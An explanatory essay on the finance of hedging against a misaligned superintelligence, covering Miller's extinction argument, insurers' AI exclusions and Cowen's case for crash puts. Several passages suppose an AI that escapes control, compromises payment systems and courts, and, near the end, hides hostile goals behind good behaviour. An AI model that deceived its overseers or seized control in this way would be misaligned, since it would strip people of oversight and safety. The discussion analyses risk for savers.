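# Should investors hedge against misaligned superintelligence? The decision when the AI's goals are unknown

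## The investor's decision and what makes a hedge worth buying

Hedging against misaligned superintelligence means buying something today that would help the buyer if an AI far more capable than people escaped human control. The idea reached ordinary savers between August and November 2026. In August the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who fear AI to trade on their fears. His *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) proposed spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on options that pay out in a crash. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios'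 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Both men also said that the models of the day could not cause extinction, a caveat that got less attention but appears in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

The Financial Times columnist Katie Martin (2026), in *كيف ينبغي للمستثمرين التحوط لمواجهة «كارثة الروبوتات»؟*, described a week in which talks with fund managers began with how to arrange a portfolio for a robot catastrophe. She found almost no sign of that fear in prices. South Korea's AI-heavy stock market fell more than 3%, but the big American indices showed no visible effect and gold held steady. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raised the question of whether savers should bother with a pension. People who work on AI risk have answered it differently. Nate Soares, president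 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has paid nothing into his 401(k) retirement account for a decade, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction over the next century at 99.9% but still saves for retirement, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*.

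### Takeover, hedge, bet, insurance, prevention

Some of this disagreement is about the odds, but much of it comes from people using the same few words to mean different things.

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. A takeover is an event in which such an AI gains lasting control over what humans can do. People may or may not survive a takeover, and the difference matters enormously to an investor, who needs separate probabilities for loss of control and mass death. The public estimates don't clearly separate the two. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean a takeover that most people survive, or a man-made plague with no takeover. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment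 at OpenAI who joined its board that September, was more careful. He expects people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he adds that most people could then die.

A hedge is a purchase that pays most when the buyer is otherwise worse off. The buyer will accept a loss on average to reduce that harm. Adam Gleave, who runs the alignment research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an example in Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. He worries that AI will make it hard for him to earn a living, so he holds shares in companies that stand to gain from AI. If AI disappoints, he loses money on the shares but still has many working years to earn it back.

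A bet is a purchase someone makes because the price looks wrong. The bettor expects to come out ahead on average, but the winnings need not arrive when money is short. Economists like bets as a test of sincerity. Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok once called a bet "a tax on bullshit", a line that Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* repeats. Cowen's challenge treats the same trade as both a bet and a hedge. He wants trades to reveal what the worriers truly believe, which is the purpose of a bet, but he also tells them to treat the cost as an insurance premium if the fear proves mistaken, which is how one thinks about a hedge. The distinction matters because a trade that loses money on average can still be a sensible hedge.

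Insurance is a hedge in which a company contracts to cover a specified loss. It is the obvious choice for fire or flood, but it barely exists for AI. The Hindustan Times column reports that the Insurance Services Office, which supplies American insurers with standard policy wordings, has released a template that excludes damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and that several big insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude such threats. The startups that hope to offer this cover are tiny. The investor therefore has to use what markets already sell (shares, bonds, options, gold, land), none of which was designed for this purpose.

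Spending on prevention, such as a donation to safety research, lowers the probability of a takeover. A hedge leaves that probability unchanged and affects only what the investor has if a takeover happens.

### Whose welfare counts

Prevention also divides investors by motive. Self-interested investors care about their own consumption and their family's, while altruistic investors also give weight to strangers. The essay *adam smith meets ai doomers* illustrates this difference with a classroom scenario adapted from Adam Smith. Someone cooking in front of the television sees deeply upsetting pictures of an earthquake that has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country. Distracted, the cook slices off the tip of a little finger and phones their mother in distress. Smith observed that a small injury to oneself can trouble a person more than a disaster that befalls people they will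 never meet.

A self-interested investor and an altruist can value a hedge with the same calculation, except that the first considers how much a dollar would improve their own life in a bad future, and the second considers how much good it could do for anyone. They differ much more on the value of prevention. A tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is a tiny benefit to the self-interested investor, who has one life at stake, but a very large benefit to an altruist who counts all eight billion. The investor in the example below is self-interested.

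### Why a dollar is worth more in a bad year

The more money a person has, the less good an extra dollar does them. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. An extra $1,000 buys a better holiday for a household that spends $80,000 a year. If the same household could spend only $16,000, the extra $1,000 would go toward the rent.

The marginal value of a dollar, written *m*, puts a number on it. It measures how much one more dollar improves the investor's life in a given future, with a dollar today counted as 1. A common assumption, logarithmic utility, makes *m* inversely proportional to spending. On that assumption the household's *m* is 2 if its spending falls to $40,000, 3 at about $27,000 and 5 at $16,000. Someone who minds hardship more than that has a steeper schedule. The general formula is

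*m* = (spending today ÷ spending in that future)^γ

where γ, a measure of aversion to risk, equals 1 in the logarithmic case. With γ at 2, the fall to $16,000 raises *m* from 5 to 25. No market quotes this number. It depends on the person's temperament and on how they would be living, and for somebody whom AI makes rich it drops below 1.

### The buying rule

Economists reason about such choices by dividing the future into states, meaning possible futures among which the investor spreads a total probability of 100%. The simplest thing one could buy is a claim that pays $1 in one state and nothing in any other. Suppose it costs 5 cents. The buyer gives up 5 cents today, when a dollar counts as 1. In return there is a probability *p* that the state occurs. If it does, there is a further probability *k*, the collection probability, that somebody pays the claim in money that still buys something.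 If the money does arrive, each dollar is worth *m*. The claim is therefore worth buying when

*p* × *k* × *m* > price.

*m* is the value of a future dollar relative to one today, so it already includes whatever the investor loses by waiting. A bettor who cares only about average profit can leave out *m* and check whether *p* × *k* > price.

Actual assets are bundles of these claims. A share, a house or a gold bar pays different amounts in different states, and its worth to the investor is the sum, over all the states, of the payoff times *p* × *k* × *m*. Press advice tends to skip this calculation. In newmoney's *Αυτά είναι τα επενδυτικά καταφύγια αν ξεσπάσει η «αποκάλυψη» της AI*, Neil Wilson, a strategist at Saxo UK, picks gold as the asset most likely to hold up in a true catastrophe. He also likes cybersecurity shares, because spending on digital defence would probably rise even if no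 catastrophe came. Both picks may be reasonable, but gold is mainly a claim on a terrible state and the shares are mainly a claim on a fairly mild one, so the shares are the wrong asset to buy as protection against a takeover.

Of the three factors, *k* is the one investors can usually ignore, because a brokerage account in a normal recession has a *k* close to 1. In a worse future, the investor benefits only if the record of ownership survives, the party that owes the money is able and willing to pay, and there is something to spend it on. If each condition independently has a 63% chance of holding, *k* is only 25%.

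### Five futures

The numbers in the table are illustrative and are not taken from any survey, forecast or market price. The last column gives *p* × *m*, the most that a $1 claim on each state could be worth to the investor today. This value assumes that payment is certain.

| State | *p* | *m* | Most a $1 claim could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 60% | 1 | 60 cents |
| AI boom with displacement | 25% | 2 | 50 cents |
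| Warning crisis | 7% | 3 | 21 cents |
| Takeover with survivors | 4% | 5 | 20 cents |
| Extinction | 4% | – | 0, since *k* is 0 |

In the ordinary years, AI changes working life at a pace that households can absorb. In displacement, ordinary households lose income and consumption share to the owners of AI, without any takeover. Signs of that worry appeared in markets in early 2026. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes an account from The Economist in which investors began to fear that AI might deliver too much, and software companies' shares fell to a third below their peak of the previous year. The investor in the example lives mainly on wages, so *m* is 2. A large owner of AI companies would set *m* below 1.

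A warning crisis is a severe AI-caused disruption during which markets still function and people can cash their claims. A wave of AI-driven hacking could be one. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, reported fears that the financial system could be the next target after a mass cyberattack on supermarkets. If an attack emptied shops and sank share prices while the banks and exchanges kept running, a claim on the crisis would pay as intended. An attack that shut down the banks and exchanges would also lower *k*, and would no longer fit the definition of a warning crisis.

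The two worst states have a combined probability of 8%, which is low compared with the estimates of the people who started the debate. Hubinger's figure for extinction alone is higher. Among the researchers in the Mint article who put a number on catastrophe or extinction, Gleave is the least pessimistic, at 15% over several decades. The example uses modest odds so that the result does not depend on an alarming forecast, and readers can substitute their own numbers.

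A claim that pays only in extinction is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because *k* is 0 and so the product is 0. If the investor shifts another 4 percentage points of probability from the ordinary years to extinction, the only change in the last column is that the claim on ordinary years falls from 60 cents to 56.

Takeover with survivors is the hard case. The claim on it has almost the same maximum value as the claim on a warning crisis. Although the takeover is little more than half as likely, the investor would need the money much more. Suppose the claim costs 5 cents. (No one sells such a claim; the price represents whatever an investor gives up today to hold something that might keep its value under a takeover.) The claim is worth 0.04 × 5 × *k*, or 0.2*k* dollars, so it is worth buying only if *k* is above 25%.

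The claim loses money on average, returning only 4 cents for every 5 spent even if payment is certain. At the 25% threshold it returns 1 cent, but the investor still breaks even in welfare because the money arrives when a dollar does five times as much good. This is why losing money on average does not count against a hedge, and why the value of this one depends so heavily on two numbers that nobody can look up.

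The threshold for *k* is the price divided by *p* × *m*. If the probability of the state is halved to 2%, *k* must exceed 50%. At the original 4%, *k* must exceed 62.5% if life under the AI is only hard enough for an *m* of 2, while an investor with the steeper schedule, whose *m* is 25, should buy once *k* passes 5%.

An investor should buy only a limited amount of a hedge that passes the test, because each dollar collected makes the next one less valuable. The household from before has logarithmic utility and spends $80,000 today and $16,000 after a takeover. If *k* is 50%, the first claim is worth 10 cents, twice its price. Once the household holds claims on $16,000, payment would raise its spending after a takeover to $32,000. At that level *m* is 2.5 and the next claim is worth 5 cents, the same as its price, so the household should stop buying. The claims cost $800 in total, so even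 a hedge that passes comfortably may justify spending only about 1% of a year's budget.

Whether *k* under a takeover is closer to 50% or to zero depends on what the AI wants. Thompson (2025) argues from a simple economic model that an acquisitive superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything, because people who keep producing are worth more to it than people left with nothing. An AI that had no use for human output and wanted the land and energy people use would not have this reason to hold back.

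## The case that no hedge is worth buying

An asset that pays out only if humanity goes extinct is worthless. Some writers go further and argue that every asset would fail at once in the futures people fear most, so looking for a hedge is pointless. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, developed an early version of this argument while writing about how AI companies raise money, but it applies to any investor deciding what to hold.

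### Three outcomes and an asteroid

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), Miller imagines a firm that tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He considers three outcomes. In "unsuccessful", the firm fails and its investors lose money. In "riches", it builds an enormously profitable AGI, and money keeps its value. In "foom", a word he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AGI improves its own software until it far exceeds human intelligence, and money loses its value in the process.

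Miller's list of ways old investments might stop mattering includes the extermination of mankind and new rulers who redistribute wealth regardless of who owned it. It also includes pleasant outcomes that a foom could bring, such as an end to scarcity or a world so rich that past savings look trivial. Under the buying rule, a hedge fails in these cases for different reasons. After extermination or confiscation, *k* is zero because nobody pays the claim. After an end to scarcity, somebody might pay it in full, but *m* is close to zero because another dollar no longer improves anyone's life. An investor looking for a hedge can ignore the pleasant cases, since they leave no harm to reduce.

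Miller gave a simpler illustration in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. Suppose a huge asteroid might hit the earth and would kill everyone if it did. Miller says you should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if it hits, you only lose money you could never have spent. Someone who thinks a strike is 90% likely should take the same side of the bet as someone who thinks it is 1% likely. A bet that the asteroid will hit is worthless to both of them, so its market price would be near zero even if every trader expected a strike.

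### Why extinction drops out of the choice between assets

The economist Robin Hanson, whose reply appears with Miller's chapter, says the chapter's main point is that a share price estimates the firm's returns only in futures where money still has value, although people care about all futures. To see why, suppose the investor in the running example has a dollar to put into either government bonds or AI shares. The payoffs below are invented, and the second column repeats *p* × *m* from the earlier table. Both assets pay nothing after a takeover, which is Miller's unproven assumption.

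| State | *p* × *m* | $1 of bonds pays | $1 of AI shares pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 0.60 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| AI boom with displacement | 0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Warning crisis | 0.21 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Takeover with survivors | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Worth to the investor** | | **$1.31** | **$1.37** |

The shares are worth slightly more than the bonds. If the probability of extinction rises from 4% to 52% and the other four states shrink in proportion, each of those four becomes half as likely. Both assets then lose half their value, leaving the bonds worth 66 cents and the shares 69. The shares stay ahead at any probability of extinction short of certainty, because extinction adds zero to the value of both.

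It does change how much to save. Both assets were worth more than the dollar they cost at 4%, but they are worth less than that at 52%. The investor would then do better to spend the dollar now, which supports the case for saving less.

Extinction cancels out of the comparison only if its added probability is taken proportionally from the other states. Suppose the investor decides that many of the futures in which AI booms will end in extinction, and moves 10 percentage points from displacement to extinction. The bonds are then worth $1.11 and the shares $1.07, so the order flips. Extinction still contributes nothing to either asset, but displacement, the state in which the shares did best, has become less likely. A pessimist who thinks successful AI is what kills people therefore has a reason to hold fewer AI shares, and Miller's argument does not remove it.

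Katie Martin found almost no sign in share indices or gold prices that investors fear an AI catastrophe. By the same reasoning, this is weak evidence that they dismiss extinction, since traders who expected it would have little reason to prefer one of those assets to another. It is better evidence that they do not expect a warning crisis soon, because such a crisis would move prices while people could still profit.

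### How a more dangerous plan attracts investors

Miller draws a perverse conclusion from this. He asks Muehlhauser to imagine an entrepreneur whose research plan will lead either to riches or to an ordinary business failure. Investors think failure is too likely and put their money elsewhere. The entrepreneur then finds an "evil" plan that has the same chance of riches but would destroy humanity if it failed. The firm can now truthfully tell investors that other companies' shares are very unlikely to do better.

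Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of riches is 10%, that $1 of the firm's shares pays $5 in riches and nothing otherwise, and that $1 of bonds pays $1 whenever money has value. For simplicity, set *m* to 1 wherever people survive. Under the safer plan, the shares are worth 50 cents and the bonds $1. Under the evil plan, the shares are still worth 50 cents, but the bonds are worth only 10 cents because there is a 90% chance that nobody survives to hold them. The firm becomes the better investment only because its plan makes competing investments worth less, not because its own prospects improve.

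Miller's chapter gives a starker example with two research paths. The first has a 50% chance of failure, a 50% chance of riches and no chance of a foom. The second has a 1% chance of failure, a 1% chance of riches and a 98% chance of a foom. If the dividends are the same, a small self-interested investor should find the two equally attractive, because the choice matters only if there is no foom, and in that case the shares beat a bond exactly half the time on either path.

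Investors may even prefer a firm that has made itself incompatible with safe designs, because a firm whose foom would kill everyone can credibly promise to deliver profits instead. If programming methods existed that made a foom likely to be friendly, a firm using them and its shareholders would have every reason to choose a utopian foom over riches once they could, so investors could not believe the firm's promise of profits.

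All these comparisons set one investment against another, but an investor could also spend the money. Under the evil plan, the shares return 50 cents of value for a dollar that could have bought a dollar's worth of dinner. An investor who believed the firm's pitch should therefore buy neither the shares nor the bonds. Miller's result is strongest where the money is already committed to investment, as in a pension fund, or where the added danger is too small to change how much people save. Miller saw part of this himself. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book *Singularity Rising*, Hanson credits him with the argument that AI development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought everyone else would gain or lose as much as they would.

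### Counting only the change in risk

Muehlhauser raised an obvious objection with Miller, asking why investors would fund a project that might kill them. Nobody can stop an asteroid, but investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and urge others to refuse too.

Miller answered with an analogy to a mine from Tolkien. The mine probably holds mithril, an extremely valuable metal, but digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The miner asks you to invest. If you decline, someone who doesn't believe in Balrogs will probably invest instead. If this expedition collapses, another will dig sooner or later, perhaps for a government that wants the metal for weapons. You face the danger whether or not you invest, so you may as well own a share of the mithril.

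For Miller, the relevant quantity is the probability of destruction if you invest minus the probability if you don't. If a company has a 4% chance of killing everyone and your $10,000 doesn't measurably change that chance, the 4% has no bearing on whether you should buy the shares, however much it matters to your life. Miller argues that a small investor makes no difference because small investors can't permanently move a share's price. If a share is fundamentally worth $20 and a small buyer nudges the price above that, someone else sells and the price falls back. Even Bill Gates with $100 million of IBM stock would count as a small investor in this sense.

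A slight chance of influencing a future worth billions of happy years might still seem worth a sacrifice, though Miller likens that reasoning to Pascal's wager. He also observes that many people, himself included, believed the Singularity Institute, the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was making a good outcome more likely, yet still bought holidays, candy and video games with money they could have donated. This is fair evidence about what self-interested people do, but it does not make their combined effect zero. A thousand investors who each treat their own influence as nothing can together fund the mine. Miller acknowledges this by classing the danger as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal, as pollution does.

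Competition between firms makes the problem worse. Miller compares the firms to people summoning genies, each of whom must choose how powerful a genie to call up. A genie that is too weak is useless, and one above some unknown limit kills everyone. A summoner who learns that others are at work should choose a more powerful genie. If the limit is low, someone else will probably end the world anyway, so the choice matters mainly if the limit is high, when a stronger genie is better. The others reason the same way, so everyone chooses still more power. The effect depends on the firms' dangers being related but not identical. If one firm's foom meant that all of them went foom, having rivals would not affect a firm's choice.

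### Hanson's reply and Miller's answer

In his published reply, Hanson writes that the logic is "all true" but only as useful as its assumptions, which he considers extreme and unlikely. In Miller's chapter, one public company develops an entire system in one go and succeeds so fast that the world changes before anyone else can react. Hanson told Muehlhauser that he instead expects an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product, competes with several others to make that part, and adds only a little to the product's capability with each innovation. In his review, Hanson also doubts that a single human-level AI could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks. He had compared the idea to James Bond villains whose few henchmen on a private island out-invent every weapons laboratory on earth.

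Hanson also objects that an ambitious AI project is more likely to happen in a private firm, because public companies mostly take on projects that poorly informed shareholders can judge. He cites figures showing that private firms made 54.5% of American non-residential fixed investment in 2007 and that a controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of these firms. An owner who manages the firm would consider futures in which money loses its value.

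This has some force, because a controlling owner can stop the project. Their decision can therefore change the probability of extinction, which makes extinction relevant to the calculation even though the shares still pay nothing if it happens. But in Miller's mine example, an owner who is convinced that a rival will dig anyway has the same excuse as the small shareholder, so private control helps only to the extent that owners think their own restraint would make a difference.

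In the interview, Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that his analysis becomes worthless if you sufficiently discount the chance of a foom, and that the history of technology supports Hanson. He still thought there was a significant chance that an AI could go from human level to something vastly smarter within days. It would make an improved copy of itself, test the copy, let the better version take over, and repeat the process with a smarter programmer each time.

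*Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, gave a different reply, arguing that small investors were unlikely to know enough about an AGI project to influence it. The company might keep the work quiet, and honest reports would sound much like those from earlier projects that had failed. This objection is weaker now. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all publicly backed a slower pace, and GlobalCapital's editorial *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* discussed loss of control for an audience of bond investors. The editorial also reports that Dario Amodei had pointed to AI's growing ability to build its own successors, the process Miller described. Several large firms now compete, as Hanson expected, but that does not settle how fast the process could run.

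For an investor choosing a hedge, the speed of change matters more than who is right about firms. If change is sudden, most of the probability of a bad outcome lies in scenarios where no hedge pays out. If it takes years, more of that probability lies in displacement and warning crises, when people can still trade and collect on their hedges.

### Accounts, payments and courts

The version of the argument that reached newspapers in 2026 is more about the failure of financial infrastructure than about extinction. The economist Dambisa Moyo made it in an article for Project Syndicate the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Mexican newspaper Vanguardia published the article in Spanish as *Cómo protegerse del riesgo de un apocalipsis provocado por la IA*. Moyo argues that bonds and put options (contracts that pay when prices fall) would do little good under a rogue AI, which could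 compromise financial accounts, payment systems and the records behind them. Investors can expect governments to step in during an ordinary crisis, but if the AI had incapacitated governments too, enforcing contracts and property rights would become practically impossible.

When things fail together, as Moyo describes, back-ups add less protection, though *k* for a single claim need not fall. The three independent conditions behind the earlier *k* of 25% would give 63% if they always held or failed as a group. But suppose an investor buys the same protection from two sellers, each with a 50% chance of paying. If the sellers fail independently, the chance that at least one pays is 75%. If one attack would ruin both, the second contract adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. Ordinary financial safety depends on such back-ups, including courts when a debtor refuses to pay and governments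 when a bank collapses. If an AI could disable all of them together, buying more contracts would not improve the investor's chance of being paid.

Severe damage to the financial system would not require a superintelligence. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Jack Murawczyk in *The Future of Finance* that a cyberattack on one or two very large banks could badly damage the whole American system, a finding he credited to researchers at the New York Fed. If the legal order still works after such an attack, staff can rebuild records from copies and courts can sort out who owes what, so a claim may pay late and still be worth having. Moyo's scenario is different because it removes the people who would do that work.

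She accepts that land and water rights might keep their value in less extreme cases, though not in an AI apocalypse, and she doesn't recommend any asset. Her practical advice is for governments and companies, and includes isolating critical networks from the internet, licensing AI developers and installing switches that can shut down a rogue system.

### What the insurers are excluding

A column in The Economist introduced many readers to the insurance problem. The Hindustan Times reprinted it in English, and Ámbito published it in Spanish, under The Economist's copyright, as *No se puede usar el mercado para negociar la salida del apocalipsis*. The column explains that insurers are cautious because, unlike ordinary risks, some threats are too new and poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probabilities. Neither buyers nor sellers know what a fair premium would be. In the most extreme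 cases, the column adds, protection is pointless because the seller won't be around to pay. The natural seller of takeover insurance would be the AI that expects to win, and it would probably look for terms that let it avoid paying.

The standard exclusions are fairly mundane. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, wrote them for commercial general liability policies, which protect a business when others claim that it has harmed them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes libel) arising from generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is narrower and removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes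 any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

The exclusion forms are optional, but Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that she is seeing more requests to use them. Even with the exclusions, other policies still cover much AI damage. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that a cyber or property policy may cover a business whose supply chain stops when a logistics platform fails.

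All of this is poor evidence about takeover. An insurer that worried only about extinction would have no reason to exclude it, because it could collect premiums for as long as the world lasted and never pay a claim, which is the winning side of Miller's asteroid bet. Insurers write exclusions for losses they expect to survive and have to pay. Their retreat shows that one kind of protection against moderate AI damage is getting harder to buy, but it isn't evidence about whether shares, bonds or options would pay in the same circumstances.

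### Where claims still pay

The argument is sound for extinction and, at least for assets that are promises by somebody else, for any future in which an AI has disabled the records, the payment systems and the courts together. Whether *k* is zero in every takeover that people survive is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the AI's goals. Miller assumes it is zero to get his results, but he claims only that a foom has a significant chance of breaking the links on which property rights depend. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, rejects the common belief that money will stop mattering once AGI exists.

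Even if the investor treats claims on every takeover as worthless, people can still collect on claims in displacement and the warning crisis. A higher chance of extinction lowers the value of these claims, but only gradually. If that chance is 52% and the other states' probabilities shrink in proportion, a $1 claim on the warning crisis is worth up to 10.5 cents, half its earlier value. If the claim costs 5 cents, the investor should buy some unless the chance of extinction exceeds roughly 77%.

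As an example of such a claim, The Economist's column gives credit-default swaps on the debt of regional banks that hackers might cripple. These contracts pay if a borrower defaults. The trade would pay if an attack sank a few small banks, but it might not if the attack also sank the firm that sold the swaps.

None of this helps someone who expects no warning. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI Risk* first doubts the AI pessimists who say they have nothing to bet on, but then accepts this from those who expect sudden doom by an unknown route at an unknown date. For them, a crisis that gives warning has a probability close to zero, so an asset that pays out in one is worth close to nothing. Tyler Cowen's challenge assumes instead that trouble would reach the markets while investors still had time to cash in.

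## The case for buying protection against a market crash

An investor who expects AI trouble to hit the markets before anything else needs a position that gains when share prices fall, which they can get by selling shares short or buying put options. Cowen describes both as being "short the market", but they carry very different risks.

### Short sales and puts

To sell a share short, an investor borrows it, usually through a broker, and sells it at today's price, say $100. Later the investor buys a share to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $60, the short seller keeps $40, less a borrowing fee and any dividends owed to the lender. If the price has risen to $300, the short seller loses $200. The loss has no upper limit, and the broker demands more cash as the price climbs. A short seller who correctly predicts a fall can therefore run out of money before it happens, which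 Strange Loop Canon gives as a reason why shorting the market and waiting might not work.

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, until a fixed date. The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start and owes nothing more. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor pays 1 for a one-year put with a strike of 70. If the index ends the year above 70, the put expires worthless. If the index ends at 50, the seller owes the buyer 20, the difference between the strike and the market price. When the put trades on an exchange, the buyer and seller each deal with a clearing house, which takes collateral from the seller.

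A put like this, with a strike far below today's price, is called "far out of the money". It is cheap because it pays only after a very large fall. The price of 1 is a plausible assumption, not a market quote. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, gives about 1 if traders expect volatility (the typical size of the index's swings) of 27% a year and interest is ignored.

The buyer can also sell the put to another trader before it expires. Suppose that after six months the index has fallen only to 80, but panic has pushed expected volatility to 50%. The same formula now values the put at about 6, so the buyer can sell it for six times what they paid, even though the index never reached the strike.

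### Cowen's plan

Cowen had already made this argument in October 2024, in the Marginal Revolution post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*. Many people who feared AI had told him that there was no way to short the apocalypse. He replied that a trader could profit from signs of deterioration beforehand, and could even send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the few years left.

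In an August 2026 challenge on Marginal Revolution, he argued that most bad scenarios pass through periods of great worry and catastrophe, when people holding puts could cash them in well before everyone died. He concluded that the worriers should spend their $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts far out of the money and keep the rest of their portfolio "long", in assets that gain when prices rise.

Buying puts is a much better plan than shorting. The buyer can't lose more than the premium, doesn't need to borrow, and still owns shares if AI makes companies rich. Some people worried about AI object that markets price long-term risks badly. Cowen answers that this is all the more reason to buy, and he is right, because puts should be cheap if traders underrate the risk.

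*Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that people who buy puts out of savings and then die in a sudden takeover have not reduced their consumption. That is true if they would never have spent the money. But people who expect a sudden end could spend it now instead, so for them the premium is a real cost.

### What $10,000 a year buys

Suppose an investor spends $10,000 a year on puts that pay 20 times their cost in a crash, as the put above does if the index halves. The payout is $200,000, so the puts break even on average if the yearly chance of such a crash is 5%. If a dollar is worth three times as much to the investor in the crash (the *m* assigned earlier to a warning crisis), the puts break even in welfare at a yearly chance of about 1.7%. A *k* of 80% would raise that to 2.1%.

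In a reply partly to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cowen addresses the objection, among others, that nobody knows when the trouble will come. He says that people who expect calamitous events within ten years, and see the evidence piling up, should buy some puts anyway. An investor who is unsure of the timing can buy new puts every year, but must pay another premium each time. The table shows what $1 spent on puts is worth to the investor if the chance of a crash is the same every year and the puts always pay out in a crash.

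| Chance of a crash within ten years | Yearly chance | Worth of $1 of puts if *m* is 1 | Worth if *m* is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | $1.34 | $4.02 |
| 30% | 3.5% | $0.70 | $2.10 |
| 20% | 2.2% | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| 10% | 1.0% | $0.21 | $0.63 |
| 7% | 0.7% | $0.14 | $0.43 |

Cowen's advice therefore suits people who put the odds of a crash at 20% or more, but not those who put them at 10%. In the running example, a warning crisis has a 7% chance. A single claim on the crisis was a bargain at 5 cents, but if the 7% is spread over ten years, annual puts are a poor purchase because an investor who rolls them over pays the 5 cents every year.

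Unlike a pure claim on an AI crisis, puts pay out whatever causes the crash. If the investor also sees a 1% yearly chance of an equally deep and painful crash from ordinary causes, the total chance is 1.7% and the puts break even. They are much less useful in a milder crash. If the index falls by 35%, the put with a strike of 70 pays 5 instead of 20, so the crash must be four times as likely for the put to break even.

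Strange Loop Canon suggests that someone with a few million dollars to spend might get a bank to write a custom contract with no fixed end date. The contract would be complicated and expensive, and it would pay out only if the bank survived.

### A boom with a deadly tail

Tom Chivers, a science journalist, raised the objection that prompted Cowen's August post. His median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so shorting would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

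Chivers is right about short sales, which lose money in the boom and can't pay after extinction. By contrast, an investor with $1 million in shares who spends $10,000 on puts gives up 1% of the portfolio that year and still has almost $2 million if share prices double. But Chivers considers only the boom and extinction, while Cowen says most bad scenarios include something in between. They disagree about how AI would go wrong, and knowing more finance won't settle that.

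In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) says that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. Their advice to "Buy Nvidia" paid off well. Some of them recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money calls on index funds. A call is the reverse of a put and pays if the price rises above the strike. These people expect AI capabilities to accelerate in a transformative way and believe this brings a real chance of human extinction. Yglesias thinks the acceleration matters more to an investor than the extinction risk, so he treats the view that AI is a bubble as the opposite of the safety view.

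Cowen had already dismissed answers like this. He considers long positions easy bets because they can earn a normal return for their risk even if the buyer is totally wrong, so owning Nvidia shares is no evidence that someone fears AI. Yglesias partly agrees, and finds it a little embarrassing that the safety view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

Shorting AI isn't clear evidence that an investor fears it. *The AI Skepticism Map* (Tunguz, 2026) names Michael Burry and Leopold Aschenbrenner as investors with heavy short trades on AI, though their beliefs about it are nearly opposite. Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market, calls the AI companies' push for a slowdown "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that superintelligence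 could arrive by the end of the decade.

None of this matters to someone who wants a hedge and isn't trying to prove anything. An investor who expects either a boom or a crash can hold both shares and puts. Cowen allows for this in his 2024 post when he suggests going "long volatility", which means buying positions that gain from large price swings.

### Whether investors would take fright in time

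At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, many of the worriers told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an AGI could deceive people about its intentions. Cowen replied that this was a strange prediction for them to make about their own ideas, because if markets won't fall even partly in advance, then no event or argument will ever persuade the marginal investors, whose trades move the price. He asked why the worriers are already convinced if twenty more years of evidence won't convince anyone else.

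The worriers have an answer to that last question. If a capable AI would hide hostile goals, its good behaviour before acting on them is little evidence about its goals, so they can hold their view on theoretical grounds. But this makes the view very hard to test, and Strange Loop Canon calls it unfalsifiable.

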